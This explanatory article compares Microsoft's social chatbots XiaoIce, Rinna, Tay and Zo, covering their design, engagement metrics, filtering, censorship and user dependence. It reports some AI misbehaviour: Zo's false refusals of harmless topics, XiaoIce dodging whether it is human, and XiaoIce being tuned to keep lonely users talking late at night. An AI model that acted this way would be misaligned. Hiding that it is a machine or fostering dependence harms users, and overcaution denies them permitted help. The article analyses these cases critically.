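# Why Microsoft's social chatbots fared so differently in China, Japan and the United States

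## Four chatbots from one company

Between 2014 and 2016, Microsoft released the chatbots XiaoIce in China, Rinna in Japan, and Tay and then Zo in the United States. Each had the persona, or fixed character, of a teenage girl. Microsoft meant all four to be companions rather than tools. XiaoIce and Rinna gathered millions of users and kept running after Microsoft no longer owned them. Tay produced so many offensive tweets that Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours. Its replacement, Zo, ran for almost three years, but critics complained that it refused to discuss harmless subjects.

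### Company rather than tasks

A social chatbot is a program built for open-ended conversation and company. People use an assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Microsoft's own Cortana, for specific tasks like checking the weather or booking a restaurant table. According to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018), an overview by three Microsoft employees, designers of assistants want the exchange to end as quickly as possible, while designers of social chatbots want it to continue. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks XiaoIce what time it is. XiaoIce replies with something related, gives the time only at the end, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

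At first, Microsoft did not clearly distinguish XiaoIce from assistants such as Cortana. A small team of Bing researchers in China built XiaoIce in a few weeks in the spring of 2014 as an experiment in human-like conversation, according to Microsoft's *Meet XiaoIce, Cortana's Little Sister* (2014). Days later, the company called it a "social assistant" in *In China, chat up XiaoIce, Cortana's little sister* (2014), and people testing a new version of Windows Phone could reach it through the Chinese Cortana. Hsiao-Wuen Hon, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, still compared it to Siri and Cortana when he spoke to GeekWire after the Japanese launch. XiaoIce gained practical skills, including weather reports and song requests. But in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), its developers Zhou, Li and colleagues gave long-term emotional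 connection with users as the primary goal and treated the practical skills as a way to strengthen it.

Rinna's developers wanted the same thing. In *一般ユーザとの雑談会話のためのAIチャットボット*, an article on running a chatbot for small talk, Kei Sawada (沢田, 2021) also explained why they chose a schoolgirl. In Japan, Sawada wrote, people think of schoolgirls as inventors of fashions and odd turns of phrase who can chat with any generation. The choice also had a technical benefit, because a strange reply bothers users less when the character is supposed to talk strangely.

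### How the bots produced replies

Between 2014 and 2018 a bot of this kind was a patchwork of methods, and each method left a different opening for bad output.

The simplest method is for a person to write rules that specify how to answer particular messages. Rules work for a help desk, but they soon fail in small talk, as Sawada pointed out, because users can bring up anything and quickly tire of stock answers.

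For a retrieval-based chatbot, developers collect a very large number of messages and the replies people gave to them, mostly from social networks and public forums. When a user types something, the program finds similar messages in this store, ranks the replies to them and returns one of the best. Much of a bot's charm comes from the ranking. For a user who has just failed an exam, Microsoft's raters gave a middling mark to a suggestion to try again next time, and the top mark to "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass." Every retrieved reply was written earlier by a person or produced earlier by the bot, so developers can clean the store in advance. How polite the bot is depends heavily on how well they do this.

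In generation, a trained model composes the reply word by word. *りんな* (Wu, Ito and colleagues, 2016), a short paper by Rinna's developers, describes an early version that borrowed from machine translation by treating the user's message as the source language and the reply as the target language. Microsoft added neural networks to XiaoIce's main chat function in 2017. A generated reply can deal with a message unlike anything in the store, but nobody reads it before the user does. Generated replies were also not very good yet. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, human judges gave neural replies on their own less than half the average score of retrieved ones, though a mixture of the two did best.

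Most of these bots also learned from users, in the sense that developers reused what users said as material for later replies, either immediately or after filtering. On the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) reported Microsoft's promise that the bot would get smarter the more people talked to it. Whether learning from users improves a bot depends on who is talking to it and whether anyone checks the material before the bot uses it.

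The chatbots also used two cruder devices, blocklists and hand-written fallback answers. A blocklist is a list of words or topics that trigger a canned reply or a refusal. Tay had something like one, since a mention of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, brought up a safe prepared answer. When XiaoIce's search found nothing suitable, or the user's message contained improper content, the program used a line that an editor had written, such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" A blocklist matches words without regard to what the user means, so it lets through insults in innocent vocabulary and blocks harmless questions that contain a listed word. The second error is called a false refusal, and it dominates the story of Zo.

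### Counting turns

Microsoft preferred to measure success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one sitting. Wu and colleagues calculated Rinna's CPS by dividing the number of message-and-reply pairs by the number of sessions, and counted a session as finished when the user had been silent for 30 minutes.

Suppose someone exchanges 12 pairs of messages with the bot on the morning train, 2 at lunch and 16 in bed at night. That is 30 pairs in 3 sessions, so the CPS is 10. If they had exchanged all 30 pairs in one evening without a long pause, the CPS would be 30.

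Shum and colleagues expected a CPS of 1 from a web search, 1 to 3 from a personal assistant, 3 to 7 from a system for something like travel planning, and 10 or more from a social chatbot. A bot can raise its CPS in the current conversation by repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" Zhou and colleagues argued that such a bot loses its users over time, so they averaged CPS over millions of users and over periods of one to six months.

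That deals with padding but not with content, since twenty insults count as much as twenty confidences. The measure also shaped the product. In an account of Rinna's smartphone app, Microsoft explained that the system picks the replies most likely to keep a person talking. That policy is sensible for a companion chatbot, but slightly worrying when the user is lonely and talking to it late at night.

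### The four bots in order

| Bot | Launch | Main platforms | Persona | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce (China) | 29 May 2014 | WeChat, QQ, Weibo | Girl of 17 to 19 | Microsoft moved the business to a separate company in July 2020; that company's main app had closed by 2026 |
| Rinna (Japan) | 31 July 2015 on LINE, end of 2015 on Twitter | LINE, Twitter | Schoolgirl whose face users never see | Passed to a new company, rinna, in 2020; still in development in 2021 |
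| Tay (United States) | 23 March 2016 | Twitter | American girl of 19 | Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours; it came back briefly, by accident, on 30 March 2016 |
| Zo (United States) | December 2016 on Kik | Kik, Facebook Messenger, GroupMe, Twitter, Skype | Teenage girl | Microsoft closed it platform by platform between March and September 2019 |

Sources disagree slightly on some of these entries. eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Cortana's Chattier Little Sister Loose in China* (2014) dated XiaoIce's release to July 2014, when Microsoft released a second version across several services. Zhou and colleagues gave XiaoIce's age as 18, Shum and colleagues as 19, and the journalist Jonathan Vanian (2016), in *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions*, as 17. In 2017, Microsoft also released related bots for India (Ruuh, on Facebook Messenger) and Indonesia (on LINE).

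### Public posts and private chats

Weibo and Twitter are microblogging services, where posts are public by default and strangers can read, search for and share them. Weibo already had 700 million users, by Microsoft's count, when XiaoIce arrived. WeChat and QQ in China, LINE in Japan and Kik in the United States are messaging services, where people mostly write to one contact or a closed group.

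These settings differ in exposure, the number of people who see a given reply. In a one-to-one chat, only one person sees it. In a group chat, everyone in the group can, and groups mattered early for XiaoIce because users added it to 1.5 million of them within 72 hours of launch. A public post has no upper limit. Private replies can also become public, since anyone can take a screenshot. Zhou and colleagues reported that by August 2015 users had published more than 6 million of their conversations with XiaoIce. But in that case the user decides what to show, and the reply does not appear under the bot's own name to a crowd waiting for the next one.

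Microsoft's chatbots appeared on public platforms in both Asia and the United States. XiaoIce was on Weibo from its first summer, and Rinna had a Twitter account about three months before Tay did. Zo, an American bot, started out on a messaging app. The platform alone therefore explains little about why the bots fared differently. It also matters what each bot could do in public and who was provoking it.

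### The puzzle

Six days after Tay's launch, SoraNews24 (2016), an English-language site about Japan, compared Tay with Rinna. Tay had turned into a racist troll, while Rinna was complaining on Twitter about hay fever and talking to LINE users about anime. The site called the two "more or less the same artificial intelligence" and suggested that each had picked up the habits of the people who talked to it. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* noted that some of the press also compared Tay with China's XiaoIce, calling XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" bot.

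The bots shared an idea and a good deal of know-how rather than a single program, so "more or less the same" is too strong. Zhou and colleagues wrote that they designed different personas for different regions and platforms, and the Rinna team trained its own ranking system, with features chosen to suit Japanese word order.

Some people were also hostile to XiaoIce. Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016) reprinted an interview with the bot that Liu Jun, a journalist at the Chinese newspaper *Southern Weekly*, conducted on Weibo in late July 2014. Liu asked why it did not get angry when so many people made fun of it and insulted it, and XiaoIce replied, "You should ask my father." So people were baiting the bot within two months of its launch, and it survived. Microsoft took the same product idea to three countries. Its bots became celebrities in China and Japan, but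 the one in the United States caused a scandal, and its successor drew complaints for being too cautious.

### What "fared well" can mean

Calling XiaoIce a success and Tay a failure is easy enough, but it runs several standards together. Five are worth keeping apart.

Survival is the simplest measure. It covers how long the bot stayed available and why it stopped. The reason matters because a company may close a harmless product that earns nothing.

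User counts are the easiest figures to misread, and the chatbots' counts can't be ranked directly because they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues credited XiaoIce with 660 million "active users", but they meant subscribed users. Vanian reported in early 2016 that only 15 million of XiaoIce's 40 million Weibo followers chatted with it. Rinna's users are usually counted as "friends" on LINE, meaning people who had added the account. The Japan Times (2015) reported more than 300,000 of them in the first week.

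Absence of offensive output refers to what a bot produced, regardless of who saw it. Unlike offensive tweets, offensive replies in a private chat usually leave no public record, so a bot may have a clean reputation only because nobody could check its replies.

A social chatbot is useful if it gives users what they came for, which is mostly good company. Conversation-turns per session (CPS) only partly measures this. On that evidence, Zo was less of a failure than its reputation suggests. Its longest recorded session lasted 2,791 turns over nearly 24 hours, compared with 2,418 turns for Rinna's longest. But one user's session proves very little, and long sessions are not always good for users. XiaoIce's developers worried about users becoming addicted and built in a forced break. False refusals also make a bot less useful.

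Freedom from censorship here means that no government or platform dictated what the bot could discuss. XiaoIce does worst on this criterion because it went offline on one Chinese service in 2017 and afterwards avoided politically sensitive terms. Zo's refusals look similar to users, but Microsoft chose them itself, so they belong under usefulness.

The measures can conflict. A stricter blocklist may reduce offensive replies but also make a bot refuse more harmless messages, and a bot that complies with censorship may stay online longer as a result.

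## XiaoIce in China: how it was built and how people used it

Most of what outsiders know about how XiaoIce worked comes from Zhou and colleagues, who built it at Microsoft. They described the sixth version, which the company released in July 2018. Tay had failed more than two years earlier, in March 2016, when XiaoIce was a simpler program.

### One message through the system

The developers explained the program with a long conversation between XiaoIce and a user whose XiaoIce profile listed him as a 25-year-old salesman. He is nervous because his company wants him to sing in a competition. XiaoIce reassures him and mentions its idol, a pop singer called Ashin. The salesman complains of boredom, accepts a virtual hug and says he is going to bed. XiaoIce tells him to go ahead and adds that it will see its idol in its dreams, and he replies, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

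First, a module for "empathetic computing" prepares the message. It replaces pronouns with names and completes half-sentences, so the salesman's later "Okay" to the offer of a song becomes "Okay, send The Time Machine." It also fills in two lists of labels, which the developers called empathy vectors. The query empathy vector describes the user. He is asking about music and Ashin, his mood has gone from nervous to neutral, and he is a serious man who likes singing. The response empathy vector specifies that XiaoIce's reply should stay on the topic, sound happy, take a positive view of Ashin and suit an 18-year-old girl.

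A dialogue manager then uses the prepared message and its labels to select which part of the program answers. Photos go to a module that comments on pictures. Certain commands, keywords and moods set off one of 230 "skills", such as a weather forecast or a comforting routine. Ordinary text like the salesman's goes to Core Chat, the part for open conversation. There, a classifier checks for signs that the user is bored, such as "OK" or "go on", and that XiaoIce has run out of things to say. If it finds them, the program picks a new topic from a database of popular discussions, favouring topics that are recent and match the user's interests.

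Core Chat then retrieves up to 400 possible replies from a store of message-and-reply pairs, and a neural network composes up to 20 more. Another search finds up to 400 sentences from public lectures and news reports. These sentences are not replies to messages, so the program uses a map of related topics to find suitable ones. A question about Beijing, for example, can bring up a sentence about the Great Wall.

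The neural network adapts its replies to both speakers. If q is the query empathy vector and r the response empathy vector, the network first combines them into a single vector

v = σ(Aᵀq + Bᵀr)

where A and B are tables of weights that the network learned in training, and σ squeezes each resulting number into the range between 0 and 1. The network then takes v as an input at every word it produces. Without something like this, a network that has learned from many people's conversations may give its age as 16 in one reply and 18 in the next. XiaoIce kept to 18. When a user asked whether it had also been 18 last year, it answered that it had made a wish to stay 18 forever.

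Finally, a ranking program scores all the candidates on how well they fit the message, the earlier conversation and the response empathy vector. For a retrieved reply, it also compares the salesman's message with the message the reply originally answered. The team trained the ranker on examples that people had rated from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to drive it forward). XiaoIce picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold, so the same question can get different answers. It replied to the salesman, "Why not? You don't like him?"

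None of these scores directly measures offensiveness. To guard against offensive replies, the developers cleaned the store before the program searched it and had editors write replies to messages with improper content. Without the cleaning, the program could have chosen rude replies, because a rude reply can fit a rude message very well.

### Maximising expected turns

Zhou and colleagues treated conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making choices in sequence. At each turn the program is in a state s, which includes the conversation so far and the empathy vectors. It takes an action a, either a reply or a switch to one of the skills, and the user's response provides a reward. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every state, written a = π(s). The best policy has the highest expected reward, which for XiaoIce meant the highest expected number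 of conversation-turns per session (CPS) over the long run.

The developers used hand-written rules and separately trained classifiers to make XiaoIce's choices, and acknowledged that they had yet to prove the value of a single unified model. They tried to raise CPS by trial and error, mostly through A/B tests, in which some users get a new feature and others don't. The topic-changing component raised Core Chat's CPS by 0.5 in a month. Adding the neural network and the lecture sentences raised it by another 0.5 in two weeks. Comments on pictures doubled the CPS of conversations that contained pictures.

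### A persona modelled on polite users

The developers also used data to justify XiaoIce's character. For the WeChat version, they collected conversations from millions of people and labelled each person as having a "desired" persona or not, depending on whether their conversations contained inappropriate requests, swearing, bullying and the like. Most of the "desired" people were young women, so the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny, and who never showed off how much she knew.

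Zhou and colleagues' reasoning has a gap because they did not report what share of the whole sample were young women. If most were, young women would make up most of the polite people even if they were no more polite than anyone else. The analysis may also have confirmed a choice the team had already made, since XiaoIce was a teenage girl from its first summer. Spencer (2018) reported in *Much more than a chatbot*, a feature for Microsoft's Asian news site, that the developers first planned a 16-year-old and raised the age to 18 when the bot began taking on "jobs".

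The persona set XiaoIce's tone and also helped filter her replies. When the developers prepared the store of replies, they kept only the pairs that fitted her character, a sympathetic girl who doesn't swear or bully. This filter was broader than a blocklist because it could exclude a cruel remark that contained no listed word. If the developers had chosen an edgy comedian, the same procedure would have let through much more.

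### Learning from users, with a filter

Like Tay, XiaoIce learned from users. After the launch, Microsoft added the bot's conversations to its store of replies. By May 2018, these conversations came to more than 30 billion message-and-reply pairs, and XiaoIce was retrieving 70% of its replies from them.

Before reusing this material, the developers ran each pair through the empathetic computing module, which labelled it in the same way as the salesman's message. They kept the pairs in which the reply was empathetic and in character, and threw out those with personal information, garbled code, spelling mistakes or inappropriate content. An insult that a troll taught XiaoIce would thus have had to pass this filter before any other user could receive it.

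The paper doesn't show when Microsoft introduced XiaoIce's filter, so it can't prove that XiaoIce survived because it had a filter that Tay lacked. The filter it describes depends on the empathetic computing module, which Microsoft released only in July 2018, more than two years after Tay.

The evidence from before Tay is thinner. Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft group responsible for XiaoIce, wrote in Nautilus in January 2016 that 26% of the data in its core chat software came from its own conversations with people. Wang called this a "self-learning and self-growing loop" and did not mention a filter. XiaoIce was already reusing conversations with users two months before Tay's launch. The 26% can't be compared directly with the later 70%, which is a share of replies rather than of stored data.

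Microsoft had some reason to be careful by then. WeChat had banned the bot in 2014, and Microsoft worked with the platform to make it safer before it returned, according to *Microsoft's WeChat-based AI bot Xiaobing isn't racist like Tay* (McEleny, 2016), which uses the bot's Chinese name. In November 2016, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2016) that the company filtered "a range of topics", without naming them. Li Di, who led the XiaoIce team, later described "an enormous filter system" that the developers built mainly in response to the bot's removal from Chinese platforms (Sixth Tone, *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men*). Microsoft therefore probably added some of the filtering before Tay and much of it after.

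XiaoIce's main chat function had no neural network until 2017, so in March 2016 its developers could at least inspect its stored replies in advance, whether or not they cleaned them well.

### How XiaoIce handled provocation

Shortly after Tay's withdrawal, Charlie Custer, an editor at the news site Tech in Asia, tried some of the same provocations on XiaoIce over WeChat. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's Chinese AI bot knows how to deal with racist comments* reprinted parts of the exchange in English. When Custer asked what it thought of Jews, XiaoIce replied, "Must you try to teach me bad things?" When he told it to repeat that the Han were the best race, it asked why humans wanted it to pay attention to this sort of thing. Custer then wrote that all Uyghurs were terrorists, and XiaoIce asked whether he was an idiot and added, "As soon as I respond you'll just screenshot it."

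These answers suit a teenage girl with a temper, but they are also vague enough to fit almost any provocation. The program could have produced them from a list of sensitive words and a stock of sarcastic replies, without understanding racism. XiaoIce was just as evasive when Custer asked for its opinion of China's president, Xi Jinping, replying with a long laugh. McEleny reported that some of the exchanges made Custer doubt how sophisticated the bot was, though he found it more resilient than Tay.

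The persona made evasion easier, because answering a question with "Are you an idiot?" would seem like a fault in an assistant but is in character for a sassy teenager. Zhou and colleagues printed a conversation in which a user calls XiaoIce stupid, shameless and a liar. It teases back, at one point calling itself "a kind liar", and the user eventually thanks it. Teasing gives a bot a way to respond to abuse without agreeing with the user or ending the conversation.

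Custer's test is useful because it took place within days of Tay's failure, when Microsoft had had little time to change XiaoIce. It shows that the bot could deflect crude racist bait and, in the one case tried, did not repeat a slogan when ordered to. But one person's test in a private chat doesn't show how XiaoIce would have coped with thousands of people looking for weaknesses together and sharing what worked.

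### Counting users and turns

Microsoft's figures for XiaoIce's growth are impressive, at least at first sight.

| Version | Date | CPS | "Active" users | Main change to open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Retrieved replies |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Special chat modes for music and films |
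| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Neural network |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | Empathy models |

The table is from Zhou and colleagues, and the later rows include Rinna, Zo and the other sister bots. Most of the rise in CPS came early, between the second and third versions. After 2016 the average stayed at 23, although the developers were adding features that had lengthened conversations in tests. The developers explained that practical skills such as controlling lamps, which save users' time, pulled the average down. Wang had already reported a CPS of 23 in January 2016, when the table lists 19, so the figures may be less exact than they look.

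The developers compared XiaoIce's average of 23 turns per conversation with 14.6 for the latest systems on Amazon's Alexa and 9 for conversations between people, a figure from Microsoft's own user study. This doesn't show that XiaoIce was better company than a friend, since a friend may end a conversation to go to work or sleep, or because it is dull.

XiaoIce's longest text conversation in China ran to 7,151 turns in 29 hours and 33 minutes, an average of one turn every 15 seconds. Rinna's longest in Japan lasted 17 hours and 7 minutes and Zo's in the United States 23 hours and 43 minutes, but each had fewer than half as many turns. The longest spoken conversation, also in China, lasted just over 6 hours. Microsoft checked that the users were people and not other bots, but several people may have shared the account in the 29-hour conversation, because it is hard to imagine one person typing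 at that pace for so long without sleep.

User numbers are harder to interpret. The 660 million "active" users are subscribers, so they include people who added the bot once and forgot it. Other counts vary widely, probably because they measure different things. According to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft's AI bot writes poetry, hosts a TV show*, XiaoIce had 500 million "friends" in China alone. Spencer began with 660 million "online users" worldwide but ended by quoting a Microsoft executive on "100 million friends". In a 2021 report for the news agency AFP, Laurie Chen gave 660 million users worldwide and 150 million in China. That would leave 510 million outside China, which is hard to believe because the bot was famous mostly in China.

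Microsoft's test of the empathy module on Weibo has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues reported that active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, while CPS did not change significantly. They called this an A/B test but gave no figure for users without the module, so other causes, such as publicity, could account for part of the rise. "Active" can't mean all subscribers either, because XiaoIce already had about 40 million Weibo followers two years earlier.

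Sources have used that 40 million figure to count different things. On 10 March 2016, Vanian reported it as the number of Weibo followers. Two weeks later, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's apology for Tay, gave it as the number of people using XiaoIce. The technology site Ars Technica wrote of more than 40 million conversations "apparently without major incident", a line that Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* still quotes. By November, Fortune was reporting that XiaoIce talked to over 40 million users on Weibo, WeChat and similar services.

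The number of conversations is certainly wrong. Microsoft claimed 10 billion by August 2015, and even if it was counting single message-and-reply pairs, a CPS of 19 would make that more than 500 million sessions. Forty million users across all platforms is possible, since it falls between the table's figures for 2015 and 2016. But the safest figure comes from Vanian's report, the earliest and most specific, which said that 15 million Weibo followers had actually chatted with XiaoIce. Business Insider's *Microsoft taught a computer to make 'chit chat'* also misreported the CPS, giving 23 turns per session as 23 conversations per second.

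### What people talked about

People often talked to XiaoIce late at night. In 2016 Wang saw use peak close to midnight, and five years later Li Di told Chen that the busiest hours were 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. Many messages were too trivial to bother a friend with. Users told XiaoIce that the rain had soaked them, or asked whether it had eaten lunch.

Others wanted help with a broken heart. A skill called "Comforting Me for 33 Days", which starts when the program detects very negative feelings, had run in more than 50 million sessions by 2018. In a New York Times passage that Santa Clara University quoted, a scientist said friends had used XiaoIce to persuade their parents that they were in a relationship.

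Spencer reported that some fans sent so many cards and presents that the team set aside an office in Beijing to display them. Five students once ordered for six at a restaurant in case XiaoIce turned up.

XiaoIce's users did not much resemble its persona. Li told Sixth Tone that 75% of the Chinese users were male, most came from small towns and villages, and about 15% were elderly. Yet Chen found thousands of young women on forums about XiaoIce's virtual boyfriends, which were introduced after XiaoIce split from Microsoft in 2020. The company let people choose the partner's name, gender, appearance and character, so by then "XiaoIce" could refer to very different companions.

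### Dependence

Some users became emotionally attached to XiaoIce. Ming Xuan, a young disabled man in the northern province of Hebei, told Sixth Tone that he had written to the bot from a rooftop when he was about to kill himself. It answered that it would always be there, and he went back to bed. Two years later he regarded it as his girlfriend and the one thing that gave his lonely life some meaning. Another man, who called himself Orbiter, said, "Nobody talks with me except her." Liu Taolei, who has brittle bone disease, began writing to XiaoIce at 16 and called it his first love. Once, when he had not written as usual, the bot messaged him that it was very worried.

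Chen interviewed two women whose experiences differed sharply. Melissa, a 26-year-old manager in Beijing, said that confiding in her virtual boyfriend relieved a lot of pressure and that therapy was expensive and not necessarily effective. Laura, a 20-year-old student, was struggling to break free of her attachment to the chatbot. She had imagined a real person at the other end, and it took her months to accept that there wasn't one.

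Laura's mistake was common, according to Li. The developers had written that users should never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine. But in a conversation the developers published as a model of emotional connection, a new user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it answers, "Well, you'll know it after chatting with me more." The charming reply gives the user a reason to keep chatting.

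Zhou and colleagues warned that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, impossible to find in a human being, could give users unrealistic expectations and lead to addiction. They wanted the bot to help users connect with other people and never to replace them. They set a 30-minute timeout on each session to force users to take small breaks during very long conversations. They did not say how long a break lasted or when they introduced the limit. The 29-hour conversation either happened before the limit or continued through dozens of breaks.

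Judging whether an engagement target serves users is harder than judging whether they enjoy the bot. Li's defence was that talking to XiaoIce is better than lying in bed staring at the ceiling. For someone like Ming on the rooftop, it may have been much better. The developers also had a reasonable argument that people don't return for months to something that annoys them. They kept practical skills that shortened conversations because they expected those skills to build trust.

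But CPS does not distinguish between a lonely person who talks to XiaoIce every night because it helps and one who does so because they have stopped seeing friends, and it counts a dependent user's long conversations as success. The training examples also tend to favor keeping the user talking. For a user with a stomach ache, raters gave 1 point to a question about drinking hot water and 2 points to "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself."

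The salesman's bedtime conversation is a more awkward example. Zhou and colleagues presented it as a success for the topic-changing component, because XiaoIce detected that he was about to leave and drew him into talking about a song. In the same paper, they wrote that XiaoIce can tell a user who tries to start a long conversation at 2 a.m. to go to bed. The developers needed a separate rule for this because longer conversations raise CPS, so pursuing that target alone would never have given XiaoIce a reason to end one.

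Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, call this tension the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". They argue that some companies market AI companions as a source of connection while designing them to deepen dependence, in ways that often harm users. XiaoIce fits part of that description. By 2021 its users collected points for interacting and could reach an "intimacy" level of three hearts, a feature that is hard to justify as a way to relieve loneliness. Much of the testimony dates from this period, when Microsoft no longer ran the service. Journalists also naturally look for the most attached users, so a handful of interviews can't show how common dependence was.

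XiaoIce's developers had billions of conversations and could run controlled tests, so they could have learned more about its effects on users. They published results only on ratings, user numbers and CPS, and did not report whether regular users became less lonely, slept worse or saw fewer people. The long conversations show that XiaoIce held people's attention, but only anecdotes support the claim that it made them happier.

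China has since written some of these worries into law. In July 2026, it introduced its first rules specifically for AI companions, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The rules forbid companies to encourage addictive use, and they require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a pop-up warning when a user shows signs of dependence. XiaoIce's forced break after 30 minutes was stricter than the two-hour reminder. The rules go much further for minors, which Liu still was when he began his nightly conversations with his "first love". They ban AI romantic partners for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

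## XiaoIce, Chinese platforms and the state

Tencent removed XiaoIce from either WeChat or QQ, its messaging services, three times while Microsoft still owned the chatbot, despite XiaoIce's reputation for good behavior.

### Three days on WeChat

Microsoft released XiaoIce on WeChat on Thursday 29 May 2014, and by Sunday Tencent had shut down its accounts. *Microsoft, Tencent in chatbot spat* (Global Times, 2014) reported Tencent's reasons: users had asked whether the bot was leaking their chats, and Tencent said it had found the bot imitating human users and registering junk accounts in bulk. *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot* (Gao, 2014) added a complaint that XiaoIce prompted people to bring it into group chats. According to the South China Morning Post, Tencent also published screenshots of the bot using "lewd language".

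In its reply, Microsoft called XiaoIce an "innocent girl" and the ban a "brutal murder". It blamed paid commenters for the privacy story and claimed that XiaoIce protected privacy more strictly than WeChat did. Microsoft had announced an exclusive partnership with WeChat when XiaoIce launched, but Tencent said it had nothing to do with the bot.

Tencent also had a business reason to want XiaoIce gone. WeChat had more than 600 million users, whereas Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had 0.9% of the Chinese search market. Eric Jing, the bot's head developer, told China Daily that Microsoft planned to use XiaoIce to deliver search results to phones without Bing. An independent analyst, Jia Jinghua, told Global Times that Tencent was protecting its market position. But the spam complaint was probably more than a pretext, given the bot's later behavior on Weibo.

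The privacy complaint is harder to assess because Microsoft's assurances were inconsistent. In June, the company said that information stored temporarily on its servers was safe. In September, *Microsoft tries again with chat robot Xiaobing* (Wang, 2014) quoted the product manager Li Di as saying that XiaoIce wiped conversations immediately, "without any recording". Yet by January 2016, according to Microsoft, 26% of the data in XiaoIce's core chat software came from its conversations with people. Microsoft may have changed its practice by then, but anyone who confided in the bot because of Li's assurance would have had reason to feel misled.

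### A noisy return

About a month after the ban, Microsoft brought XiaoIce back on Weibo, where posts are public. It gained more than 400,000 followers in two days, according to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo*.

XiaoIce answered comments that mentioned its name, and people mentioned it constantly. Zhou Hongyi, the head of the internet company 360, complained that the bot was filling his comments with flirting, nonsense and insults. His complaint drew more than 64,000 comments, about a third of them from XiaoIce. By then, Microsoft had announced that the bot would talk only to friends and followers, only when someone tagged it, and not much faster than a human. The limits made little difference because people were tagging it.

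Some of the replies were crude. When one user mentioned going for a shower, XiaoIce, whose persona was then a 16-year-old girl, suggested bathing together. Asked about Tencent's founder, Ma Huateng, it replied "Grass Mud Horse", a Chinese pun on an obscenity. The developers had already admitted to China Daily that XiaoIce could be too talkative and cynical, because it had learned from 15 million snippets of online conversation in which sexual language was common. Whatever cleaning they did in 2014 clearly missed a lot. XiaoIce's replies were much milder than Tay's tweets, but it survived despite being rude in public on a large scale.

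XiaoIce's answers about politics were more guarded. When the Global Voices writer asked it to name China's recent leaders or its Nobel Peace Prize laureate, XiaoIce replied, "Don't talk to me about all that, I have no idea…" The writer assumed that Microsoft had installed a filter for sensitive words. That is plausible, but the reply could also have been a fallback for when the bot's search found nothing.

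### One joke for two kinds of question

Much stronger evidence of political filtering came in November 2016, when CNNMoney and China Digital Times, a site that tracks Chinese censorship, published their findings. *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) summarised them. XiaoIce gave evasive or irrelevant answers when users mentioned the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 or "Steamed Bun Xi", a nickname for President Xi Jinping. It also replied "I don't want to talk about it" when users mentioned Donald Trump, who had just won the American election. Microsoft confirmed that it filtered some topics but did not say whether it chose any of them for political reasons.

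XiaoIce answered a question containing the words "topple the Communist Party" with "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab." Charlie Custer had received nearly the same answer that spring when he told the chatbot that all Uyghurs were terrorists. The two answers are probably translations of a single stock sentence. If so, Microsoft used one prepared joke to deflect both racist bait and forbidden politics.

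If so, a blocklist probably triggered the joke both times. Both exchanges were successes for Tencent or Weibo, because neither reply could get the platform into trouble. A user who wants a chatbot to agree with a slur loses nothing of value when it declines, but a user who asks what happened in 1989 doesn't get an answer, and the joke may hide the fact that an answer exists. Users in China also couldn't easily look it up elsewhere, since the government routinely blocked Google and Wikipedia.

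Counting offensive replies can't distinguish safety from censorship here, because both reduce the number. To tell them apart, one would have to see the word list, which Microsoft did not publish, and know who chose the words.

The government would not necessarily have ordered each word to be blocked. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the Chinese state delegates censorship to technology companies, which must monitor and remove content themselves. The national internet regulator can fine them or shut them down if they fail. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, platforms generally censor with software that checks every post against a list of keywords. A company unsure what the state allows has good reason to block too much, which may be how Trump became a sensitive topic.

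Such lists can also affect people outside China. ChinaFile reported that, as of 2022, Bing's search box would not suggest terms that Beijing considered sensitive, even to users in the United States and Canada.

### The China dream

Microsoft's filter did not prevent a second removal. In the summer of 2017, XiaoIce told a user, "My China dream is to go to America," echoing Xi's slogan for strengthening the nation. BabyQ, a bot from the Beijing company Turing Robot, answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Tencent took both bots off QQ. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017), dated 4 August and relying on a Financial Times report, places both removals in that week.

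The remarks probably led to the removals, but this is unproven. XiaoIce's remark survives in a screenshot posted on Weibo, and Tencent did not publicly give it as a reason. According to Business Insider's *Tencent removed Microsoft's Chinese AI chatbot after it posted unpatriotic messages* (2017), Tencent said only that independent companies provided the group chatbots and that it was "adjusting" the services. That was a strange description of BabyQ, because Tencent had helped to develop it, according to Liu in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*. Liu could not establish whether Tencent had acted on its own or on a government order.

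A word blocklist could do little to catch XiaoIce's joke, because "China dream" was an official slogan and going to America is an ordinary wish. Only the combination was embarrassing. BabyQ's answer was even harder to catch. No blocklist can ban the word "no", so Turing Robot would have had to block the question.

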